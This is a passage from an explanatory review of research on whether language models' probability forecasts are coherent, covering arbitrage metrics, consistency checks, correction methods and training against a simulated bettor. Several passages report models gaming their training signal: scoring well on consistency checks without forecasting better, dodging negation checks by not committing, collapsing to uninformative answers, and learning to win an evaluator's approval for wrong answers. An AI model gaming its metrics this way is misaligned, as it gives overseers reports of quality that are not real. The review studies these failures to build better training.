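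The two scores differ in how they weight extreme probabilities. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both miss a total of 1 by ten percentage points, so the linear program gives each a score of 0.05. The arbitrage metric is about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The higher score for the second pair makes sense if the difference between a 1% risk and an 11% risk matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%. The linear program's result is easier to interpret. Andrews also applies it to a whole set of forecasts at once, whereas Paleka and colleagues check small groups.

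### Ten checks on language model forecasters

Paleka and colleagues wanted to evaluate forecasts without waiting years for the outcomes, including forecasts by future systems that outperform people. To test whether coherence could stand in for accuracy, they needed questions with known answers. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. The events all took place in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended.

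GPT-4o then turned these into groups of logically related questions. For example, it combined two events into a question about whether both would happen. A further check discarded groups that lacked the intended logical relation. The researchers put each question separately to eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. They tested some of the models both with and without instructions to reason first.

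The table lists the ten checks and, for each, the correlation between a model's violations (on the arbitrage metric) and its Brier score. A positive correlation means models with fewer violations forecast more accurately.

| Check | What coherence requires | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
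| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "A and B" stays within the limits that A and B set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" stays within the limits that A and B set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
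| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals the weighted average of "A if B" and "A if not B" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A check is probably a better indicator of accuracy when forecasters can't pass it with a lazy strategy, which could explain some of the variation. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. The same forecaster fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Answering 50% to everything breaks only three of the ten rules, the two conditional ones and "but", and these have the three highest correlations on the news questions. This doesn't explain all of the variation, since "but" has a correlation of only 0.20 on the questions from forecasting sites.

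The sample of models was small, and the researchers left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%. Part of the correlation also arises because stronger models are better at both coherence and forecasting. The models' error rates on the MMLU exam, a measure of general ability, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Overall coherence was thus a slightly better guide to forecasting accuracy than general ability. But a model that reasons well can still be incoherent, as o1-mini was when it failed 58% of the negation checks on the questions from forecasting sites.

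### Newer models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, most of them much newer, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. These ranges can form 14 events, such as "a small fall or a small rise". They asked each question in a separate conversation, as if from a different user, and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

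In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either of the two, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. If tickets that pay $1 are priced at these probabilities, a bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each separate event, sell a third of a ticket on the combined one, and make a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents.

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked. So, on average, changing each of its answers by at most about 0.2 percentage points would have made them coherent. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average of 20 cents. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Still, the models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

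That figure supports the claim that coherent models tend to be accurate, although some of the models were trained on data from after the dates in question, which may have included information about the outcomes. The coherence score also separated 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models with statistical confidence, while the Brier score separated only 32. Andrews and Sarkar could even compute the coherence score for GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts of single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, for which the average profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents.

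#### More logical relations

Questions that linked two stocks or several days made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. For example, Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probability that stock A would fall a lot and stock B would rise a little on the same day. Adding 16 such joint questions to the questions about each stock raised the average profit by 0.24 cents.

Part of such an increase is automatic, because extra questions can only raise the score. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were connected. In the closely connected sets, four joint questions covered every way one event could occur. For instance, a large fall in stock A must coincide with one of the four ranges for stock B, so the four joint probabilities must add up to the probability of the large fall. In the other sets, the four joint questions concerned different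 events, so their probabilities didn't have to add up in this way. Profits were higher in the closely connected sets, by about 0.1 cents when the questions were about two stocks and 0.2 cents when they were about two days. A test that uses only simple questions will therefore make a model look more coherent than it is.

#### Irrelevant remarks and other changes to the prompt

Andrews and Sarkar also added short notes from the person requesting the forecast. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70% made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. Incoherence increased most when the note expressed optimism or when a self-described novice guessed a probability of 70%. Some notes raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

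A number in the note could have this effect by pulling every answer towards it. If the note pulls every answer towards 70%, for example, it raises the probabilities of both an event and its negation, so the two no longer add up to 1. A remark about optimism might carry information about the stock, but a coherent model would then raise some probabilities and lower others to match.

Giving the model useful information had mixed effects on its coherence. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the model more coherent, but telling it to count these frequencies itself made it less coherent. Naming the company and adding a news headline also made it less coherent.

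GPT-OSS-120B gave far more coherent answers when related questions appeared in the same prompt. Asking about an event and its negation together reduced the profit, and asking all 14 questions at once reduced it almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. The model can evidently make its answers agree when it can detect how the questions are related. Users normally ask separate questions in separate conversations, so an evaluator who groups related questions will overestimate the coherence that users experience.

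Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Its contradictions were therefore mostly stable, whereas Smolin and Wilder found large random variation in other models' answers. Andrews and Sarkar tested only one model and one kind of forecast, so the effects may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

### Calibration does not reveal incoherence

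Developers report calibration more often than coherence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that a well-calibrated model can still seriously contradict itself. A model that answers 40% of a set of trivia questions correctly and states 40% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence in three mutually exclusive answers to the same question would total 120%.

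Their test, CoherenceBench, measures both properties. It checks whether confidence in rival answers adds up to 1, whether it respects the rules for combined and implied claims, and whether it survives paraphrasing. The researchers compared three ways of measuring the confidence of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters:

- ask the model to state a probability that its answer is correct
- ask whether the answer is true, and use the model's internal probabilities for the words "True" and "False"
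- ask the question 16 times and count how often the model gives the same answer

With the first two methods, the model was nearly always close to certain, even when it was wrong. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was over 70 percentage points. Repeated questioning reduced the gap to 25 points, which is still large.

Repeated questioning also exposed more contradictions than stated probabilities did. One check used two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" The model should be at least as confident about the easier question "Where was Steven Spielberg born?", because answering the two-step question correctly requires knowing this too. The model was less confident about the easier question in 31% of cases with repeated questioning, and in 4.9% with stated probabilities. The second figure is lower mainly because a model that is nearly certain of everything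 has similar confidence in both answers, so it can't break the rule by much.

The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose a model is 90% sure that George Lucas directed *Jaws* and certain that Lucas was born in Modesto. Asked where the director of *Jaws* was born, it will answer "Modesto" with 90% confidence. If it is only 60% sure where Spielberg was born, it fails the check, though its beliefs are mistaken but not contradictory. Matta and colleagues also acknowledge that how often a model gives an answer may not reflect what it believes, in which case the contradiction is an artifact of the measurement.

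Their other results are mixed. A version of Llama 3.1 70B with further training on human feedback was slightly better calibrated than the original, but its errors on combined claims were 15% worse. Asking the smaller Llama 3 8B to reason step by step improved its calibration and left its large sensitivity to paraphrasing almost unchanged. But it cut errors on combined claims by 41%, which does not fit the paper's broader conclusion that common methods of improving calibration leave such violations unchanged.

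*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that methods for measuring confidence can be well calibrated and still give results that differ between equivalent prompts, or that don't change when the meaning of an answer does. A developer who wants both calibration and coherence therefore has to measure both.

### Why the nearest coherent forecast scores better

The correlations do not show whether making forecasts coherent would make them more accurate. Joyce's theorem gives a reason to expect some improvement, since for every incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set with a better total score. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007; journal version 2009) proves a more general version. The proof also shows that moving to the nearest coherent set gives a better score.

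The manager gives 0.6 to finishing on time and 0.6 to finishing late, which can be plotted as the point (0.6, 0.6). The outcome will be either (1, 0), for finishing on time, or (0, 1), for finishing late, and the total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. Coherent forecasts add up to 1, so they lie on the line between those two outcomes. The point on that line nearest to the manager's forecast is (0.5, 0.5).

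The move from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) meets the line at a right angle, so Pythagoras's theorem applies:

0.52 (old total) = 0.50 (new total) + 0.02 (squared length of the move)

The theorem guarantees a lower total score whichever claim is true, but not a lower score for each forecast. Here, the forecast for the true claim gets worse, with its score rising from 0.16 to 0.25, while the score for the false claim falls from 0.36 to 0.25.

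With more events, each possible outcome is a corner of a cube with one dimension per event, and the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of those corners. These forecasts form a region without dents or holes, so moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point in the region brings it closer to every point in the region, including the corner for the actual outcome.

The improvement can be larger than the guaranteed minimum. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% to a hurricane hitting Miami this year and 55% to one hitting Florida, numbers that Predd and colleagues use for a more abstract example. The nearest coherent forecast is 75% for both. The total score changes as follows:

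| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A hurricane hits Miami | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| One hits Florida but none hits Miami | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| None hits Florida | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The theorem covers every continuous scoring rule that is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real probabilities. The Brier score, where lower is better, is one such rule. If a forecaster's real probability is 0.6, announcing 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, while announcing 0.65 gives 0.2425. For other rules, the proof replaces ordinary distance with a measure that matches the rule. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) extended the result to rules that are not sums of scores for individual events.

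In the arbitrage metric, the trader's payments exactly equal the improvements in a logarithmic score, which is also a proper scoring rule. The metric therefore equals the improvement that a correction can guarantee under that rule.

For fairly coherent models, however, the guaranteed improvement is tiny, because it equals the squared distance to the nearest coherent forecast. On a day when GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed profit was at its average of about 0.002, some coherent set of probabilities differed from each of its 14 answers by at most 0.002. The guaranteed improvement in the total Brier score was therefore at most 14 × 0.002², or about 0.00006. Spread over 14 forecasts, this is negligible beside the 0.019 difference between the best and worst models' average scores, so the theorem cannot account for the 0.91 correlation. More likely, the abilities that make a model accurate also make it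 coherent.

### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues tested whether correcting a model's forecasts helps in practice. They built a system called ArbitrageForecaster, which works in three steps.

1. Take a forecasting question and write one or more logically related questions, such as its negation.
2. Ask the original model for a probability on each.
3. Replace these with the prices that the trader in the arbitrage metric would choose, and return the new probability for the original question.

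If the model gives 0.5 to the event and 0.6 to its negation, the system returns about 0.45. It can also repeat the process with the corrected forecaster in place of the original model. The researchers did this up to four times with GPT-4o mini, but cost limited them to a few of the ten checks.

A single correction doesn't ensure coherence. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. For the first question, the system averages the first two probabilities and returns about 0.55. For the second, it averages the last two and returns about 0.65, so the two answers still disagree.

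Even so, the corrections made the model more coherent on the checks they used, and repeating the corrections helped further. Coherence improved most on the negation check and least on the expected evidence check. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved coherence on both. But the corrections did not reliably improve coherence on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the total score for a group of questions, but ArbitrageForecaster returns an answer only to the original question. For negation, the theorem implies that the corrected answer has a better logarithmic score than the average score of the model's two original answers. If the model handles the plain question better than its negation, the correction mixes a good answer with a worse one. A correction is most useful when the model's errors on the two questions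 are about equally large, or when someone needs both answers.

The experiment also suggests a problem for training. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan describe a similar weakness in tests of logical reasoning, where a model can pass a negation check by refusing to commit to either a claim or its negation. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random, or having a second system look for checks that the model is likely to fail. They expect that a model without a consistent picture of the world would struggle to pass many different checks, but they did not test this.

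### Coherence as a by-product of training on outcomes

A developer can also test whether training for accuracy makes a model more coherent. In theory it should, because a forecaster gets the best average Brier score by stating how often events happen given the available evidence, and those frequencies satisfy the probability axioms.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They generated about 52,000 questions from news reports, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding it for correct answers and good Brier scores but not for coherence. The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, had a better Brier score on new open-ended questions than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

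Chandak and colleagues also ran the ten consistency checks on a set of questions that Paleka and colleagues had written about events up to 2028. Average violations on the arbitrage metric fell by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. (The main text of the paper gives an improvement of 44%, but the detailed results show 15%.) The change varied greatly between checks:

| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
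|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Double conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |

After training, the model was more accurate, but its forecasts violated the simplest rule, negation, more than before. Its average negation violation was above 0.04, the score of a forecaster who gives 60% to both an event and its negation. This may be partly because only a small share of the training questions were yes-or-no, while the consistency checks consist entirely of such questions. Training on outcomes did not remove the need to check coherence separately.

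A developer could combine the two aims by rewarding accurate answers to related questions as well as to the main one. Lee, Yang and colleagues proposed this in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) because a model rewarded only for outcomes can easily do well by luck. A model that predicts an election winner with 99% confidence earns a high reward if the candidate wins, even if its reasoning was poor. Lee and colleagues would also ask, for example, whether the candidate will lead the polls in October. A model that understands the race should be more likely to do well on both questions than one that guessed the winner.

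Lee and colleagues had some indirect evidence that considering related questions helps. The winner of one Metaculus competition for AI forecasters improved its predictions by asking the model about additional possibilities. For example, if the question was whether the economy would first shrink in the autumn, the system also asked about the summer and the winter. But Lee and colleagues did not run a training experiment themselves.

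Their proposal also gives up the main attraction of a coherence penalty, which is that it requires only the model's own answers. Leading the polls makes winning more likely but does not guarantee it, so the axioms do not fix how the two probabilities must relate unless the model also gives conditional probabilities. Someone, or another model, has to find out what happened in October before the developer can give the reward. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou have since trained a model with a Dutch-book penalty, which does not require checking what happened.

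## Training a model against a bettor who exploits its probabilities

A developer can calculate the largest guaranteed profit without knowing any outcomes, and so can add it directly to a training loss. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author study, tested this on small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A bettor finds bets that guarantee a profit at the model's probabilities, and training adjusts the model to reduce that profit. This removed most of the contradictions it targeted. But some models became coherent by giving answers that had little to do with the truth, until Dragonevskiy added a penalty for inaccuracy.

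### Why predicting text produces contradictory probabilities

Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training creates some of the incoherence. Suppose two authors wrote equal amounts of a model's training text. One always asserted that vitamin C prevents colds, and the other always denied it. The first wrote 70% of their texts informally and the rest formally, and the second did the reverse. A perfect predictor of this text would give the claim a probability of 0.7 after an informal prompt and 0.3 after a formal one.

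The probabilities are coherent within each style, because those of the claim and its negation add up to 1. But a bettor can sell a $1 ticket on the claim for 70 cents in an informal conversation and buy the same ticket for 30 cents in a formal one. The payouts cancel out whether or not vitamin C works, so the bettor keeps 40 cents, a profit of 0.2 per unit of stake.

More data or a larger model would not help, because 0.7 and 0.3 are the real frequencies in the text. The usual loss scores each prediction in its own context and never compares the probabilities the model gives the same claim in two contexts.

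Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor has made no mistake, since style is evidence about who is writing, and attributes the problem to the difference between imitating text and answering questions. The formality of a user's question is not evidence about vitamin C. A model trained only on text cannot learn this, so the developer has to specify which contexts should not affect the answer.

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, had already found that a model trained on text from consistent authors can be inconsistent. They trained 60 small models from scratch on an artificial language that could express only the ranking of 200 objects. Each model's training text came from 15 simulated authors, who never contradicted themselves but disagreed with each other. Some of the models violated transitivity in more than 15% of checks.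 Betz and Richardson then trained the models on texts they had generated from their own strongest beliefs, which made the models more coherent.

The theorem covers models trained only to predict text. Chat models receive further training, so the theorem does not show how large the effect is in them.

### Why the bettor checks only a few claims at a time

The linear program that Andrews and Sarkar used can find the best bets on a modest set of claims. For large sets with complicated logical connections, even checking whether the probabilities are coherent is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the set grows. Dragonevskiy therefore limits the bettor to small groups, such as a claim and its negation, or two premises and their conclusion.

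A bettor who can combine only a few bets misses some contradictions. A forecaster who gives 50% to each of three horses in a race is safe from a bettor who can combine only two bets, because any two of the probabilities add up to 100%. A bettor who can combine three sells the forecaster a third of a $1 ticket on each horse, collects 50 cents, pays out at most 33 and keeps about 17. Letting the bettor combine more bets sets a stricter standard of coherence. Dragonevskiy predicted that training against bets on pairs would make a model coherent on new pairs, but not on groups of three.

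Small checks can also constrain long arguments. Suppose an argument starts from one claim and adds one premise at each of ten steps, and the model gives each of these eleven claims a probability of 99%. The chance that at least one is false is at most 11%, so a coherent model must give the conclusion at least 89%. Dragonevskiy suggests that this would expose models that are too confident at the end of a long argument. But the rule only sets a minimum, and a higher probability can also be coherent because the conclusion may be true for other reasons.

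### The loss

The full loss has three parts:

total loss = task loss + λ × bettor's profit + μ × average of (p − t)²

The task loss trains the model to answer yes-or-no questions about facts correctly. For the bettor's profit, Dragonevskiy used two kinds of pair, for which the best bets have simple formulas:

- a claim and its negation: |p(claim) + p(negation) − 1| / 2
- the same claim in two answer formats: |p(first format) − p(second format)| / 2

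If the model gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 in two formats, the bettor makes a profit of 0.2, as in the vitamin C example. The bettor can make at most 0.5 on either kind of pair.

The last part is the accuracy anchor, the Brier score of the model's probability, p, against the truth, t. It applies to claims in the bets that the developer knows to be true or false. Claims about fictional people and objects have no anchor, because the honest answer is a probability near 50%.

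In principle, the anchor does not conflict with reducing the bettor's profit, since Predd and colleagues' theorem implies that removing an incoherence can lower the total Brier score whatever the truth is. But the anchor requires known answers, which the method otherwise does not need.

### A first measurement that met its own stopping rule

Before training anything, Dragonevskiy tested whether existing models were incoherent enough to justify the project. The project would stop if the median violation was below 0.05 for every model. The test used 600 groups of related claims about subjects such as capitals, mountain heights and river lengths. Each model answered in three formats: yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian.

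All four models were below the threshold, with medians between 0.000 and 0.024. Dragonevskiy accepted this result for the planned measure, but then examined the data more closely and found two kinds of large violations that the median had hidden. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median violation on negation was 0.47 in the Russian yes-or-no format, close to the maximum of 0.5. The same model gave different probabilities in Russian and English, which allowed an average profit of 0.15.

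Larger models were not always more coherent. The bettor's average profit between the two languages was 0.02 for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 0.06 for the one with 7 billion. The larger model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals and people's ages, but its median violation was 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths.

Some apparent contradictions came from how the model was questioned. In one early run, a lettered answer option began with the same token as the Russian word for "true", which reversed the model's answers. The numbered format was also unreliable, because its answers barely correlated with those in the other two formats. Dragonevskiy noticed these faults because the bettor's profits from differences between formats were suspiciously high.

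Searching the data after the planned measure has failed is a reasonable way to find a hypothesis, but it provides weak evidence that the hypothesis is true. Dragonevskiy therefore set new criteria before each main training experiment. The criteria were in the author's own files, not a public registry, so outsiders cannot confirm when they were written.

### Training without the anchor

The first training experiment left out the anchor. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 1,000 steps, with four runs on the task loss alone and four on the task loss plus the bettor's profit. On claims that were not in the training data, the median negation violation was 0.237 before training. It rose to 0.331 after training on the task loss alone, but fell to 0.003 when the loss included the bettor's profit.

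But two of the four runs with the bettor did no better than chance when Dragonevskiy tested them on short chains of reasoning, such as working out that Anna is older than Carl from the facts that Anna is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carl. Another run answered 97.5% of these questions correctly, slightly above the 95% average for models trained on the task loss alone.

The model collapsed in two ways. In one, it gave every claim a probability of about 50%, which leaves the bettor no profit on either kind of pair but contains no information. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities unrelated to the truth. For example, it could give 0% to "Everest is higher than Mont Blanc" and 100% to the negation. Both answers are completely wrong, but a bettor who only compares them has no sure profit.

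Once a model reaches either state, the bettor's profit is zero and the coherence term no longer corrects the model. Coherence is a poor objective by itself because it is compatible with many wrong answers. The task loss included true answers to factual questions, but in half of the runs this did not keep the model accurate.

Betz and Richardson had seen a similar loss of information. They trained their models on a fact that contradicted the models' existing beliefs. When the models kept writing and training on new texts, they accepted the fact and adjusted their other beliefs. But their probabilities moved to about 50% on everything when they trained only on the new fact and a fixed set of their old beliefs.

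Models can also collapse when they are rewarded for giving the same answer repeatedly. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for giving its own most common answer. With prolonged training, the reward rose sharply while accuracy on new problems collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that the same kind of reward helped Qwen2.5-3B on science questions at first, but the model converged on a single output after 500 steps. Only models specialised in mathematics avoided this.

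Encouraging varied answers is only a partial remedy. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouragement which treats all answers alike leaves their ranking unchanged. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, such encouragement can keep the right answer from disappearing but cannot make it the more common one.

### Adding the anchor

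Dragonevskiy then repeated the experiment with the anchor, a smaller weight on the bettor's profit, and ten runs. Every 200 steps, Dragonevskiy scored the model for accuracy and coherence on separate validation questions, keeping the best version from each run. The table gives averages over the runs. The figures for the untrained model and the model trained on the task loss alone are from this second experiment.

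| Measure | Untrained | Task loss alone | With bettor, no anchor | With bettor and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity violation | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on reasoning chains | 73.0% | 94.0% | 70.4% | 91.4% |

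With the anchor, the model became coherent without measurably losing accuracy. Accuracy on reasoning chains was slightly lower than with the task loss alone, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. Two of the ten runs still failed the stability test, one of them narrowly.

The transitivity result partly contradicts Dragonevskiy's prediction. Transitivity involves three claims, and the bettor had bet only on pairs, yet the trained model violated transitivity less than the untrained model did. Conjunctions also involve three claims (A, B, and "A and B"), but they did not clearly improve in the first experiment. The transitivity questions used the same relations as the training pairs, such as "higher than", so the benefit may carry over between questions that share vocabulary.

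A small number of known answers may be enough to anchor the training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on an evaluator's judgements of its answers eventually learned to win approval for wrong ones. Using prompts with known answers for 1% of the training prevented this. That experiment did not involve probability axioms, and Dragonevskiy did not test how few known answers would be enough.

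### How much of the improvement comes from the bettor

The anchor alone might have made the model more coherent, since probabilities of 100% for every true claim and 0% for every false claim are always consistent. Dragonevskiy therefore trained ten more models with the anchor but no bettor.

| Measure | Task loss alone | With anchor | With anchor and bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violation | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
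| Profit between formats | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The improvement between formats came entirely from the bettor. On negation, the anchor alone cut violations by more than half, which makes sense because it gives the model the right answer to both the claim and its negation. The bettor removed nearly all of the remaining violations.

The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from another family. It reduced the model's average negation violation from 0.221 with the task loss alone to 0.076, and halved the bettor's profit between formats.

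Dragonevskiy used this model to test whether the training had only taught it to recognise a particular phrase. The training questions expressed negation in Russian as "it is not the case that", and the new test used "it is false that". On the new phrase, the model's median violation was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the model trained without the bettor. On the familiar phrase, its median violation was less than 0.00001. Most but not all of the improvement therefore carried over to the new wording.

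In all these experiments, Dragonevskiy supplied the bettor with pairs of claims whose relation was known. In ordinary text, the bettor would have to find related claims itself. To test a simple version of this search, Dragonevskiy replaced the bettor with a small neural network and gave it four genuine pairs and four decoys at a time. A decoy might combine one claim with the negation of an unrelated claim, so that no bet on the pair was certain to make money. The network's only inputs were the model's probabilities and surface features, such as negation words and the number of words the claims shared.

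The network learned to put about 75% of its stakes on genuine pairs, up from about half. Training the model against this network made it roughly as coherent as training against the exact bettor did. But accuracy on reasoning chains averaged only 73.5%. The claims also still came from fixed templates, and nobody has shown that such a bettor works on free text.

### A larger model, and coherence through extreme confidence

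The results were less stable on Qwen2.5-7B. Training eliminated the measured negation violations and roughly halved the profit between formats. But in one of the four runs, accuracy on facts fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. Dragonevskiy later tried a smaller weight on the bettor's profit, and separately a larger weight on the anchor. None of the four new runs collapsed, but two runs per setting is weak evidence. The right balance between the two weights evidently depends on the model.

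The untrained 7B model was nearly certain of almost every answer, including on the checks where it appeared most coherent. Answers that are nearly all 0% or 100% tend to be either almost perfectly consistent or almost completely contradictory, which fits the model's near-zero violations on capitals and near-maximal violations on river lengths. A low violation score can therefore come from blanket confidence, and training on that score would not make the confidence more reasonable.

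Size may not be the cause, because SmolLM3-3B, the only model from another family in the first measurement, was much more confident about real subjects than fictional ones, as it should be.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and replace each incoherent set of answers with the nearest coherent one. Dragonevskiy tried this on the untrained model's answers to 206 pairs of claims about the real world. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that expressed the same claim in two ways.

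A bias towards answering "yes" could explain part of the difference. Suppose a claim is true, and the model gives 90% to the claim and 60% to its negation. The nearest coherent answers are 65% and 35%, which are both on the right side of 50%. The bias raised both original answers, and the correction cancels it out. If the model is instead asked about the same claim twice, the bias raises both estimates of that claim's probability, and averaging them doesn't remove it.

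The fall in accuracy is consistent with the theorem that the nearest coherent answers have a better total Brier score. Suppose a model assigns a true claim a probability of 55% in one wording and 20% in another. The correction changes both to 37.5%. The total Brier score improves from about 0.84 to 0.78, but the first answer drops below 50% and now counts as wrong.

The model trained with the bettor was 84.8% accurate on facts, which Dragonevskiy cites to show that training was better than correction. But training on the task loss alone produced 83.2% accuracy, so a fairer test would correct the answers of that model. Correction also requires the developer to ask the related questions every time the model is used, whereas training is done only once.

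### Stopping beliefs from drifting

Coherence also limits how beliefs should change over time. If someone expects that tomorrow they will, on average, be 66% confident in a claim, they should already be 66% confident today. New evidence may move a belief up or down, but a coherent person expects the change to be zero on average. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

*Martingale Score* (2025) uses this idea to measure whether models merely entrench their first opinions. It tests how well a model's initial belief predicts how that belief changes after further reasoning. For example, a model gets a high (worse) score if it raises its probability whenever it starts above 50% and lowers it whenever it starts below.

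In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned the same property into a training loss. They asked a model to answer one multiple-choice question many times in a row, each time on a new line, and recorded its probabilities for the options at every line. The model's own answers give it no new information about the question, so the average probabilities should stay the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

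Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 60% on the first line. On the second line, its probability for A is 90% if it wrote A on the first and 30% if it wrote B. The average is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%, so the model's belief drifts upwards by six percentage points. If the two later probabilities had been 80% and 30%, the average would have been 60%, with no drift.

The loss compares an earlier line with a later one:

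loss = average of cross-entropy(probabilities on the later line, probabilities on the earlier line)

Cross-entropy is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The method estimates each set by averaging over many sampled lists. It holds the later set fixed, so training moves the early probabilities towards the later ones. In the example, it would move the first probability from 60% towards 66%. Kim and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a small enough loss guarantees a small drift.

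They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on commonsense questions, then tested them on those and two other sets of questions. Drift fell substantially in both models. The table compares the original Llama model, asked each question directly, with the trained Llama model, given one or five of its own sample answers in the prompt. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

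| Test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, trained (one / five samples) | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, trained (one / five samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 61.2% | 62.3% / 62.2% | 24.6 | 12.3 / 15.7 |
| Science | 80.5% | 81.5% / 80.5% | 12.5 | 19.4 / 8.5 |
| Commonsense | 78.0% | 78.0% / 77.0% | 10.7 | 11.4 / 6.7 |

Accuracy barely changed. Calibration improved on all three tests with five sample answers, but only on the general knowledge test with one answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reducing drift does not guarantee better calibration. For example, a model that gives option A 100% on every line, for every question, has no drift. The loss does not rule this out, although no such collapse occurred in these experiments.

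### Imitating a Bayesian model

Another approach is to build a program that updates its beliefs correctly and train a language model to imitate it. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simulated flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the assistant must infer from the user's choices how much the user cares about each.

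The program starts by treating 624 possible users, each with different preferences, as equally likely. After each choice, it uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities. Suppose a user picks a ten-hour flight for $100 over a four-hour flight for $750. The user may want a low price or enjoy long flights, so the program keeps both possibilities open until later choices distinguish them. It recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

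Language models did much worse. Gemma 2 9B was right 37% of the time after one round and had not improved after five. Human participants improved from 39% to 47%.

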